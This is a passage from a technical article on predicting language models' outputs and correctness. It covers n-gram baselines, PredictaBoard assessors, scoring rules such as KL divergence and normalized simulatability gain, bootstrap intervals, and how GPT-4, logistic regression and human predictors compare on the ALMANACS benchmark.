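| The token that actually came next in the text | 69.6% | 54.9% |

Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the model's output, so the figures of 79% and 68% are not forecasts. Nguyen describes the result as an approximation of the model's forecasts, not an explanation that could be used to predict which rule will apply. The fixed rule is the only n-gram entry in the table that someone could have used without seeing the model's output first. It and the closest unbroken context use the same counts, so the difference of almost nine points between them comes entirely from choosing the context length afterwards. A better way of choosing in advance, such as a classifier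 that learns from the context which rule to use, might achieve some of that gain.

A large enough set of rules could match any model's top token. It would only need one rule for each token in the vocabulary, giving that token a probability of 100%. Nguyen checked for this by measuring the distance between the rule's full set of probabilities and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On TinyStories, the average distance was 0.47 for the fixed rule and 0.27 for the closest of all rules. The larger set of rules therefore describes the model better, although part of the improvement comes from choosing the closest rule after seeing the model's probabilities.

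The last row of the table comes from the models' accuracy on the held-out texts. The actual next token predicts the model's choice better than the fixed rule does. No real predictor has access to that token, but the comparison is a useful reference point. Language models learn to predict text, so a predictor that is good at predicting text will match much of their behaviour without any information about the particular model.

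Nguyen also trained the same model five times on the same data in different orders. Where the five versions gave similar probabilities, some n-gram rule usually came close to them, even if the context was rare in the training text. Where they differed, no single rule could fit all five. Part of a model's behaviour therefore depends on chance differences in training, such as the order of the data, and no predictor that uses only the training text can recover it.

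These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Nguyen notes that leading models in 2024 could already write a rhyming poem about mathematics, which takes more than matching short strings of words. The developers of today's leading models rarely publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count its n-grams. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by n-gram models. When those models had arbitrary probabilities, the transformers learned them less well than simple counting did, although earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can represent any n-gram model. Agreement between a transformer and an n-gram rule is therefore weak evidence that the transformer works by counting.

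### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Users often care more about whether a model's answer will be right than about what the answer will be. An *assessor* estimates the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly. It is trained on past questions, each labelled 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't.

On Yes/No questions with known answers, predicting whether the model will be correct is the same task as predicting its output, since a wrong answer must be the other option. On multiple-choice questions, predicting correctness is easier in one respect, because the assessor does not have to predict which wrong option the model will choose.

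Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, compiled the marks of 41 language models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They represented each question in four ways: with embeddings from an OpenAI model, with two older methods that build on representations of single words, and with counts of short word sequences. For each representation they trained two versions of logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. This gave 492 combinations of language model and assessor. The two versions of logistic regression differ in their penalty: one penalises the squares of the weights and the other their absolute values. (The paper's list of settings appears to have their labels the wrong way round.)

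Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the assessors did poorly. Most were only slightly better or worse than two baselines, a random guess and a constant forecast equal to the language model's average accuracy. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the best assessors gave the first a higher probability of success about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a measure that gives 0 to the constant forecast and 1 to a perfect one, the best scored about 0.15. No way of representing the questions was consistently best, and small language models trained as assessors did worse than the simple classifiers.

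Pacchiardi and colleagues measure how many questions a user could safely hand to the model. The assessor accepts the questions with the highest predicted chance of success and rejects the rest. If a user tolerates one error in ten, and the assessor accepts 30 of 100 questions, of which the model answers 27 correctly, the usable share is 30%. The strongest language model in the collection was right 75% of the time, so reaching 80% on the accepted questions required rejecting only some of the likely failures. At 90% the usable share fell sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every assessor. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the same assessors on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, another collection of reasoning tasks, the usable shares were lower still. The best combinations also differed, so a good result on one test was a poor guide to which assessor would work on another.

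These results show that simple classifiers can learn little from the wording of an exam question about whether a model will get it right, but they don't show that the errors are unpredictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier assessors that did better. One predicted success across more than 100 tasks more accurately than the tested models' own confidence did. Others were small language models that almost halved the errors of larger ones on certain tasks by predicting where the larger ones would fail. People, by contrast, were only marginally better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed in a 2024 test.

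*PredictaBoard* also allows assessors that use a language model's activations from processing the question, but not its answer. The text-based assessors are the natural baseline for these white-box tools. That baseline is so weak on MMLU-Pro that a tool could clearly beat it and still be of little use to someone who needs to know when to trust the model.

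## Scoring the predictions

Which of two predictors does better can depend on the measure of error. For one of the two target models in ALMANACS, the template average does better than the nearest neighbour on one measure and worse on two others.

In the formulas below, *y* is the target model's true probability of answering Yes to a question, and *p* is the predicted probability.

### Distance and divergence

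For a Yes/No question, the *total variation distance* is the absolute difference between the two probabilities:

TV = |*y* − *p*|

An average distance of 0.15 over a test set means the predictions were off by 15 percentage points on average. An error of 15 points counts the same whether the predicted probability was moderate or close to 0 or 1.

*KL divergence* compares the probabilities as ratios:

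KL = *y* ln(*y* / *p*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*) / (1 − *p*))

The score is zero when the prediction is exactly right and has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2, which some papers use. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same base.

Suppose the true probability is 0.80. Predictions of 0.60 and 0.99 are about equally far away, with distances of 0.20 and 0.19, but their divergences are very different:

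- **0.60:** 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.09 nats
- **0.99:** 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = −0.17 + 0.60 = 0.43 nats

The second prediction does badly because of its last term. The target model outputs No 20% of the time, but the prediction assigns it a probability of only 1%.

A prediction of 1 has an infinite KL divergence if the target model ever answers No, and one such prediction makes the average over the whole test set infinite. Researchers therefore limit predictions to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. A paper that reports KL divergence should state the limit, because it affects the score. With a true probability of 0.80, a prediction of 1 scores 0.43 if the upper limit is 0.99 and 0.88 if it is 0.999. The same issue arises in ALMANACS, which lets its language model predictor give any number from 0.00 to 1.00.

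The table shows how the four forecasts from the earlier example of five questions on a line score on both measures. It covers two cases: a true probability of 0.95, where the trend continues, and one of 0.30, where it breaks.

| Predictor | Prediction | TV, truth 0.95 | KL, truth 0.95 | TV, truth 0.30 | KL, truth 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
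| Three neighbours | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 1.73 |

Across the two cases, logistic regression and the average have nearly the same mean distance (0.34 and 0.33), but logistic regression has a much higher mean KL divergence (0.87 compared with 0.29). This is because logistic regression was almost perfect in one case and confidently wrong in the other, and KL divergence penalizes confident errors heavily.

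### Proper scoring rules

A measure should not reward a predictor for reporting a probability that differs from its actual estimate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution of the outcome. The rule is *strictly proper* if no other forecast does equally well. They treat higher scores as better, but most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

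Suppose a researcher sees only one answer per question and penalises the forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to that answer. If the target model says Yes with probability *y*, the expected penalty is

−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) = H(*y*) + KL

The entropy H(*y*) is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster expects because the answer is random. It does not depend on the forecast, so a forecaster can reduce the expected penalty only by reducing the KL divergence, which is smallest at *p* = *y*. The logarithmic penalty is therefore strictly proper, and so is KL divergence, because it is the expected penalty minus the entropy.

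Absolute error fails the test because a forecaster can lower the expected error by exaggerating. Each answer counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If *y*, the probability of Yes, is 0.80, the expected absolute difference between the forecast *p* and a single answer is 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*, or 0.8 − 0.6*p*. An honest forecast of 0.80 has an expected error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1.00.

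Mills and colleagues compare predictions with the recorded probability, *y*, instead of a single answer. A prediction equal to *y* scores zero on both measures, but *y* is usually uncertain when the prediction is made. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that *y* is 0.90 and a 40% chance that it is 0.10. The overall chance of a Yes is then 0.58.

| Prediction | Expected TV | Expected KL |
|---|---|---|
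| 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

The best prediction under distance is the median of the plausible values, which here is the value in the likelier case. Under KL divergence, the best prediction is the mean, which here is 0.58.

The template average is the constant that best fits the training answers under KL divergence, but under distance the template median fits at least as well and often better. Researchers who report distance should therefore include the median as a baseline, since an explanation might beat the average only because the average is the wrong constant for that measure.

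Mills and colleagues report distance alongside KL divergence because distance is easier to understand and always lies between 0 and 1. Squared error, (*y* − *p*)², is a reasonable compromise, since it is strictly proper and also stays between 0 and 1.

### Rankings and labels

*Spearman rank correlation* measures how well the predictions order the questions, ignoring the size of the probabilities. A researcher ranks the questions by true probability and again by predicted probability, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. If the true probabilities are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, predictions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 get a perfect score. The measure is therefore useful to someone who wants to know which requests a model is most likely to refuse, but not to someone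 who needs the refusal rate.

The score also depends on which questions the researcher ranks together. Mills and colleagues rank all the questions on a topic together, and these come from 15 templates. The template average makes the same prediction for every question in a template, yet it has a mean correlation of 0.33 for flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl. This correlation comes entirely from differences between templates. Within a single template, it would be undefined because the predictions are constant.

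Many studies record only the target model's answer, not its probability. *Accuracy* is then the share of answers that the predictor gets right. If the predictor gives probabilities, the researcher usually counts anything above 0.50 as a Yes, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. Accuracy is a proper score for such predictions but not a strictly proper one. According to *Prediction scores*, a guide to such measures, scores of this kind ignore some aspect of the prediction, and accuracy ignores its confidence.

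*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well predictions rank questions whose outcomes are labels. It is the chance that a random question with the answer Yes has a higher predicted probability than a random question with the answer No, with ties counting as half. A constant guess scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The assessors that ranked a correctly answered exam question above a wrongly answered one about 70% of the time had an AUROC of about 0.7.

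Suppose a predictor gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 to three questions with the answer Yes, and 0.45 and 0.20 to two with the answer No. It orders five of the six Yes–No pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83, and its accuracy is 80%. Halving every prediction leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but puts all five predictions below 0.50, so accuracy falls to 40%. Low accuracy with a high AUROC suggests that the predictions are informative but need rescaling.

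AUROC is also easier to interpret than accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. If a model approves 90% of requests, always guessing Yes gives 90% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### When the measures disagree

The ALMANACS results for the two simplest baselines show how much the choice can matter. The figures are averages over the 12 topics.

| Measure | flan-alpaca, average | flan-alpaca, nearest neighbour | vicuna, average | vicuna, nearest neighbour |
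|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| TV distance (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Spearman (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

For flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, the average wins clearly on KL divergence, but the nearest neighbour is slightly better on distance and clearly better on ranking. For vicuna-7b-v1.3, the nearest neighbour wins on all three, though only just on KL divergence. (The paper prints identical topic-by-topic Spearman figures for both target models, although the averages differ, so only the averages are usable.)

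This is probably because a copied answer is often close but sometimes confidently wrong. On vicuna's answers to harmful requests, the nearest neighbour has a lower distance than the average (0.20 against 0.27) but a higher divergence (0.31 against 0.28).

A few confident errors can also make explanations look harmful. When the language model predictor received vicuna's own explanations, its mean KL divergence rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Almost all of the rise comes from one topic, situational awareness, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27 while the distance stayed at 0.12. Reporting both measures makes it easy to spot a result that depends on a few such errors.

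### Uplift as a share of the possible improvement

A gain of four points in accuracy means more when the baseline is already at 90% than when it is at 60%, because there is less left to improve. Let *a*₀ be the accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ the accuracy with it. The largest possible gain is 1 − *a*₀, the *headroom*. Mayne and colleagues divide the actual gain by the headroom to get the *normalized simulatability gain*:

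NSG = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

Since 1 − *a*₀ is also the baseline's error rate, NSG is the net share of the baseline's errors that the explanation removes. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if accuracy does not change, and negative if accuracy falls.

For Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose from 65.73% to 69.51%, a gain of 3.78 points. The headroom was 34.27 points, so NSG is 3.78/34.27, or 11.0%. The same gain from a baseline of 90% would give an NSG of 37.8%. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro added 8.06 points and those from Claude Opus 4.5 added 7.38, but both models have an NSG of about 28.4% because the baseline for Claude Opus 4.5 was higher.

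Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG becomes more variable as the headroom shrinks. Suppose a baseline predicts 990 of 1,000 answers correctly. If adding the explanation happens to raise or lower that count by three, NSG is 30% or −30%, respectively. At a baseline of 100%, NSG is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The range of NSG is also lopsided, with a maximum of 1 but a minimum of −99 when the baseline is 99%. Averaging NSGs across datasets is therefore risky. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on one dataset and falls from 99% to 98% on another of the same size. The NSGs are 20% and −100%, with a mean of −40%, although the explanations helped far more often than they hurt. Averaging the accuracies first gives a rise from 74.5% to 79% and an NSG of 17.6%. Mayne and colleagues also average accuracies before they normalise, at least when they compare a model's own explanations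 with those of other models. Reporting both accuracies next to any NSG is good practice.

### The limit set by inconsistency

NSG assumes that 100% accuracy is possible, but an inconsistent target model puts the limit lower. A researcher can estimate that limit by resampling:

1. Ask the target model each test question many times, with the same settings as in the original record.
2. Find the most common answer to each question.
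3. Calculate how often the target model gives that answer.
4. Average this share over all the questions.

With few runs, the share of the most common answer overestimates the limit. After one run, that share is always 100%. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common answer's share averages 62% after ten runs and 54% after a hundred, though the true limit is 50%. One remedy is to find the most common answer in half of the runs and measure its share in the other half. This estimate tends to be too low, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely answer, so the limit lies roughly between the two estimates.

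A predictor's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two runs of the model agree. If a model says Yes to a given input 70% of the time and No otherwise, two runs agree only 58% of the time, but always predicting Yes is right 70% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible.

The oracle figures given earlier for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, 77.8% and 91.0%, are the highest possible NSG for each model. Combined with the baseline accuracies, they imply that a perfect predictor would be right about 93.6% and 97.4% of the time. In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues attribute 5–15% to inconsistency across the Qwen 3 family. The range appears to be in percentage points of accuracy, since the figure for Qwen3-32B is 6.4 points.

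If *c* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach, a fairer denominator for NSG is *c* − *a*₀. The two models have almost the same ordinary NSG, about 35%, but with this denominator Qwen3-32B's explanations score clearly higher, at about 46% compared with 38%. The smaller denominator also makes the result less stable.

Even the adjusted score gives no credit for an accurate statement of uncertainty. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked its answer arbitrarily. If that was true, an ideal forecast for a similar dilemma might be 50%, but a test based on single answers would count that forecast as no better than guessing. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the two models' answer distributions, using either repeated samples or token probabilities. KL divergence is a suitable measure for this comparison.

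### Confidence intervals

One predictor may score better than another only because of the particular questions in the test. The *bootstrap* estimates this uncertainty by drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, and recalculating the difference in scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

For a benchmark built from templates, the researcher should draw whole templates and not single questions, because errors on questions from the same template are not independent. For ALMANACS, the procedure would be:

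1. For each test question, subtract one predictor's error from the other's.
2. Within each topic, draw 15 templates with replacement, and keep all 50 questions from every template drawn.
3. Average the differences over all 12 topics.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *N* questions come in groups of *m*, and the differences for two questions in the same group have a correlation of *r*, the test is about as informative as one with *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With 9,000 questions in groups of 50 and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, that is about 833. The correct interval would be more than three times as wide as one from resampling questions individually. A single topic would have the equivalent of only 69 independent questions, and the bootstrap is less reliable with just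 15 templates to draw from.

It is better to compute an interval for the difference between two predictors' scores than to compare their separate intervals. When Mills and colleagues compared human and language model predictors, they gave each condition its own 95% interval and found that every explanation's overall interval overlapped the control's. This comparison could have missed a real improvement, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is reliable. For example, if two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 and differ by 3, their 95% intervals overlap, although the difference is more than twice its own standard error of 1.4. When both predictors answer the same questions, the difference is often even more precise, because hard questions tend to raise both predictors' errors.

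Real data can have families of questions too. Mayne and colleagues built their question pairs from records that differ in at most two features, and one record can be the altered version of several others. A researcher can avoid this overlap by using each record in only one pair, or allow for it by drawing related records as a group.

Their published intervals, which they describe as clustered across the five predictors, are narrow, about 0.7 points either side of the gain for Qwen3-0.6B. The width suggests that they drew question pairs and kept the five predictions for each pair together. The predictors' average gains range from 4.8 to 11.9 points, so drawing the predictors themselves would probably have given much wider intervals. If they did draw question pairs, the intervals show how the result might change with other questions from the same seven datasets, but not with other predictors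 or datasets. The uncertainty from changing predictors or datasets is probably much larger, since average NSG ranged from 6.0% on one dataset to 42.8% on another.

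## Comparing a capable language model with the simple predictors

A language model used as a predictor can read the questions and apply general knowledge to them, whereas the simple predictors only process numbers computed from the questions. In the invented scheduling template, no training question contains the phrase "a court will ask for the logs", but a language model can work out that a court is more like a journalist than like a budget. Mills and colleagues therefore compared their four simple predictors with GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023. They later gave explanations to the same predictor, so GPT-4's score without explanations is the control for the whole benchmark.

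### How GPT-4 makes a prediction

For each test question, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the ten training questions most similar to the test question.
2. Put them in a prompt, each with the target model's recorded probability of Yes.
3. Add the test question and ask GPT-4 for the target model's probability of Yes, as a number from 0.00 to 1.00.

GPT-4's weights stay fixed, and it retains nothing from one test question to the next. Its only information about the target model is the ten examples in the prompt.

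The first step is the same kind of search that the nearest-neighbour predictors use, and only the treatment of the retrieved answers differs. Suppose that in six of the ten examples somebody outside the company may find out, and the target model's probability of Yes is about 20% in each. In the other four, nobody will find out, and the probability is about 70%. The average of the ten answers is 40%, but a reader who notices the pattern would predict about 20% for the question about the court.

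### The scores

The table gives the mean KL divergence over the 12 topics, where lower is better.

| Predictor | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b-v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Template average | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Three neighbours | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |

On a question where the true probability is 50%, a divergence of 0.15 corresponds to an error of 25 percentage points, 0.11 to 22 points, and 0.10 to 21 points.

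GPT-4 ranks first for both target models, with logistic regression 0.01 behind each time. Logistic regression achieves 80% of GPT-4's improvement over the template average for flan-alpaca and 89% for vicuna.

GPT-4 probably gains something from reading its ten examples beyond what averaging their answers would give. Mills and colleagues did not include a ten-neighbour average among their baselines, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. Going from one neighbour to three lowers the divergence by 0.05 for flan-alpaca and 0.03 for vicuna. If the divergence has a fixed part and a part inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, averaging ten neighbours would give about 0.14 and 0.12, respectively. The true scores could well be worse, because the tenth neighbour is less similar to the test question than the third. GPT-4 scores about 0.04 better than this estimate for both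 target models.

### What a lead of 0.01 is worth

GPT-4's lead over logistic regression is much less certain. Mills and colleagues round their means to two decimal places, so a reported difference of 0.01 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02. GPT-4 leads for both target models, but this is only mild evidence of a real lead because both sets of answers come from questions built in the same way.

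Logistic regression also had 50 times as much data as GPT-4. It learned from all 500 training questions for the template, while GPT-4 was given ten. Including all 500 would have taken about 48,500 words per prompt, and the standard version of GPT-4 in 2023 accepted roughly 6,000. If both had been limited to ten examples, GPT-4 would probably have won easily, because ten are very few for fitting a formula with 768 weights. But predicting a new model with GPT-4 in this way would still require recording all 500 answers, because the ten examples were chosen as the most similar of the 500.

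The selection of templates biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because it puts logistic regression at a disadvantage. Suppose, as in the earlier example of this bias, that it raises GPT-4's divergence by 0.6 times as much as logistic regression's. If it raised logistic regression's divergence by just 0.025, it would raise GPT-4's by 0.015, and the difference would account for GPT-4's whole lead of 0.01. If the effect were larger, logistic regression would do better on unselected templates.

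It is therefore unclear from the published scores which of the two is the better predictor, but both are well ahead of the other three, by at least 0.04 for each target model. A researcher with several hundred recorded answers per scenario loses little by using logistic regression, which runs in seconds and costs almost nothing. Reporting a language model's score without the logistic regression score would be a mistake, because readers could easily assume that only a language model could achieve it.

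There is also a cheap way to build a stronger baseline from the two, which is to average their forecasts. For a true probability *y* and forecasts *p*₁ and *p*₂,

KL(*y*, (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2) ≤ ½ KL(*y*, *p*₁) + ½ KL(*y*, *p*₂)

The inequality holds because the logarithmic penalty is a convex function of the forecast. It means the mean divergence is at most about 0.105 for flan-alpaca and 0.085 for vicuna. The actual figures would be lower wherever the two predictors err in opposite directions. For example, if the truth is 50% and the forecasts are 40% and 60%, their average is exactly right.

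### Differences between topics

GPT-4 and logistic regression do seem to make different errors, because their ranking changes from topic to topic. These are three of the 12 topics for flan-alpaca, again with the mean KL divergence:

| Topic | Logistic regression | GPT-4, no explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| AITA | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Hiring | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. AITA is named after an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

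Logistic regression leads by a total of 0.05 on these three topics. GPT-4 leads by an average of 0.01 over all 12, so it must lead by a total of about 0.17 on the other nine, or roughly 0.02 per topic. Its overall lead is therefore the net result of gains and losses that are often larger than 0.01. With only 15 templates per topic, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The hiring result is unsurprising, since the nearest-neighbour predictor also did well there. The ten most similar examples contain much of the information needed for prediction.

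It is less clear why GPT-4 does badly on the other two topics. When the examples don't settle who is in the wrong, GPT-4 may predict the answer it would give itself, while a model with 3 billion parameters may respond to something else, such as a single emotive word. Logistic regression has no answer of its own to substitute. To test this explanation, a researcher could ask GPT-4 the test questions directly and check whether its prediction errors lean towards its own answers. A baseline built from other language models' behaviour, like the one in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), would also help.

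General knowledge can make a predictor worse. A study that uses only a language model as its baseline may report a large uplift from an explanation on a topic like sycophancy when the explanation has only corrected the predictor's bias. Logistic regression on the same topic would reveal this if it did as well without the explanation as the language model did with it.

### Adding explanations to the examples

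Mills and colleagues then repeated the predictions with explanations added to the examples in the prompt. GPT-4 still had to predict the answer to the test question, for which it got no explanation, so an explanation could help only if it contained something that carried over from one question to another. They tested four kinds:

- **Counterfactual:** a similar question to which the target model gave a clearly different answer.
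- **Rationalization:** the target model's own written account of why it gave its answer.
- **Attention:** a score for each part of the question, taken from the weights that control how much the model draws on that part when it processes the text.
- **Integrated Gradients:** a score for each part of the question, calculated from how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a neutral reference to the real question.

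The first two kinds can be produced from a model's inputs and outputs, while the last two require access to its internal computations.

Averaged over the topics, GPT-4's divergence with explanations was between 0.08 and 0.10, compared with 0.10 for flan-alpaca and 0.08 for vicuna without explanations. No method was reliably better than the control. There was room for improvement, since halving GPT-4's divergence would have produced an easily visible difference.

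The case of Integrated Gradients shows how an explanation can be accurate and still fail to help. Let *F* be the model's output, *x* the numbers that represent the input and *x*′ the reference. The score of the *i*-th number is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from *x*′ to *x*. The scores always add up to the total change in output, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

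Suppose one model takes inputs *a* and *b* and outputs *ab*, while another outputs 1.5*a* + *b*. With a reference of zero, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, both models output 6, and Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 3. If *b* then changes to 0, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, but a reader with only the scores cannot tell which to expect. The scores correctly describe the model's behavior on one example, but prediction requires knowing how it would respond to another. Scores from several examples would eventually distinguish the two models. GPT-4 had ten examples to compare, but it would have had to work out the rule itself.

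A counterfactual explanation is just another question with the target model's answer, so it adds nothing for a predictor that has already used the whole record. GPT-4 had only ten examples, so a well-chosen counterfactual could still have given it new information, but the explanations did not reliably improve its predictions.

Rationalizations depend on how well the target model can describe its own behaviour, and a 2023 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters may do this poorly. Mayne and colleagues found in 2026 that self-explanations from 18 newer models improved prediction, removing 11–37% of the baseline's errors. The ALMANACS result therefore shouldn't be extended to self-explanations in general.

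### Checking that GPT-4 can use an explanation

Explanations might also have failed because GPT-4 could not make use of them. To check this, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a synthetic linear model, whose answers follow a known formula, so they could write explanations they knew were true.

They used two such explanations. One described the model correctly but vaguely, and the other gave the weights. An invented model that approves requests for leave illustrates the difference. Its probability of Yes is 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where

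*z* = 0.5 + 1.5 × (length of service) − 2 × (how busy the season is)

A vague explanation might be that long service makes approval more likely and a busy season makes it less likely. A reader can't tell from this which effect is larger when an employee with a service score of 1 applies in a season with a score of 1. With the weights, the reader can calculate that *z* is 0 and the probability of approval is 50%. If the service score rises to 2, *z* is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

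The mean KL divergences on the synthetic model were:

| Predictor | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no explanation | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, vague explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, weights | 0.16 |

The vague explanation reduced GPT-4's divergence by 44%, and the weights reduced it by 70%. GPT-4 can evidently use an informative explanation, and a more precise one helps it more. The lack of uplift on the real target models is therefore less likely to come from the predictor's inability to use explanations.

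Without an explanation, GPT-4 did worse than a constant at predicting the synthetic model's outputs, so the ranking on the real target models doesn't hold everywhere. A likely reason is that the synthetic model's weights followed no pattern that GPT-4 could infer from general knowledge, so relying on that knowledge made its predictions worse.

The apparent benefit of the vague explanation also depends on the baseline. With the explanation, GPT-4's divergence is 0.24 lower than the control's, but only 0.05 lower than that of logistic regression, the best predictor that had no explanation. The first difference measures how much the explanation helped GPT-4, and the second measures how much a researcher would gain over using logistic regression. Both are legitimate, but a paper that reported only the first would make the explanation seem far more valuable than it was.

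Logistic regression did only slightly better than the average, which is surprising for a linear target. This is probably because a formula can be linear in the properties that matter, such as length of service, without being linear in the 768 numbers of an embedding.

Even when given the weights, GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.16, whereas a program that applied the formula to the correct input values would have scored zero. GPT-4 may have estimated the values incorrectly or made arithmetic mistakes. A nonzero score therefore does not prove that an explanation is incomplete, since an imperfect predictor can make sizeable errors even with a faithful and complete explanation.

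The check is limited because both explanations were very informative. It shows that GPT-4 can benefit from a good description of a simple model, but not that it would benefit from a partly correct description of a complicated one, which is the most that current methods are likely to provide. A more demanding check would degrade the true explanation in stages, for example by replacing one weight in five with a random number, then two in five, and so on. The point at which GPT-4's improvement disappears would show how good an explanation must be for the benchmark to detect it.

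### People in place of GPT-4

A language model might also use explanations differently from a person, and people are usually the intended readers. Mills and colleagues therefore had ten human labellers make predictions on 1,848 prompts, about 185 each. The overall conclusion was the same as with GPT-4.

People and GPT-4 disagreed on some things, but the study is too small to show much about where they differ. If the prompts were divided evenly among the control and the four explanations, each condition had about 370. If the divergence of individual predictions has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible for a mean near 0.1 with occasional large errors, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 0.03 either way. An explanation would have to remove nearly a third of a divergence of 0.10 before the difference became clear. Within a single topic, each condition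 would have about 31 prompts and a margin of 0.10, so even large disagreements between people and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because questions from one template tend to produce similar errors.

The human study is therefore useful mainly for checking whether people gain much more from explanations than GPT-4 does. Its 1,848 predictions would probably have been enough to reveal such a difference, but they are too few to establish that people and GPT-4 gain the same amount, or that either gains nothing. A larger study could use its labellers more efficiently by testing the same questions with and without explanations, and showing each version to different people.

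### Newer target models and predictors

Mills and colleagues published ALMANACS in December 2023 and revised it in February 2025, but both target models date from 2023. No rerun on newer models appears to have been published. Later researchers, including Poché and colleagues, cite ALMANACS but have designed their own tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is close to a partial update. It uses GPT-5-mini as the predictor and compares importance scores put into words with the target model's own rationales, both of which resemble explanations in ALMANACS. But its questions and target models are different, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from ALMANACS.

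Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model would be easy. Leading models now accept prompts long enough to hold all 500 training questions from a template, so the language model and logistic regression could work from the same data, which would remove the largest imbalance in the comparison. If the language model's lead grew, that would suggest the original lead was only 0.01 mostly because of the ten-example limit. Otherwise, logistic regression on embeddings probably captures most of what can be learned from the record.

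Replacing the target models is harder to reason about. Mills and colleagues found that logistic regression had larger errors on more capable models, but a more recent result suggests that more capable models may be easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities can predict its decisions, and whether its decisions can predict its stated probabilities. The choices of weaker models were only loosely related to the beliefs inferred for them. Stronger models came closer to following a threshold, making one choice when the inferred belief was below a certain level and the other when it was above. Predicting these stronger models in a new setting also took less information specific to that setting.

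The two results are compatible. A model with a sharp threshold gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which can raise a simple predictor's error even when the pattern is no harder to learn. A predictor that could locate the threshold would predict such a model very well.

On such a target, the gap between the weakest and strongest baselines would probably be much wider than in *ALMANACS*, so the choice of baseline would matter more. An explanation that only stated the threshold might lead to much better predictions than the template average, yet add nothing for a language model that had already inferred the threshold from the examples. *ALMANACS* cannot show how often this would happen because its two target models are too weak. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cannot either, because it predicts from stated beliefs and decisions instead of scenario embeddings. Running all five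 predictors on a current model, with a sample of unfiltered templates alongside the filtered ones, would measure it directly.

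## Checking for shortcuts and leaked answers

A language model can predict a target model well without knowing anything about it. It may solve the task itself, which works when the target is usually right. This raises the score it gets without explanations and leaves little room for uplift. The explanation may also give away the answer, which creates uplift unrelated to how the target decides.

### A predictor that solves the task itself

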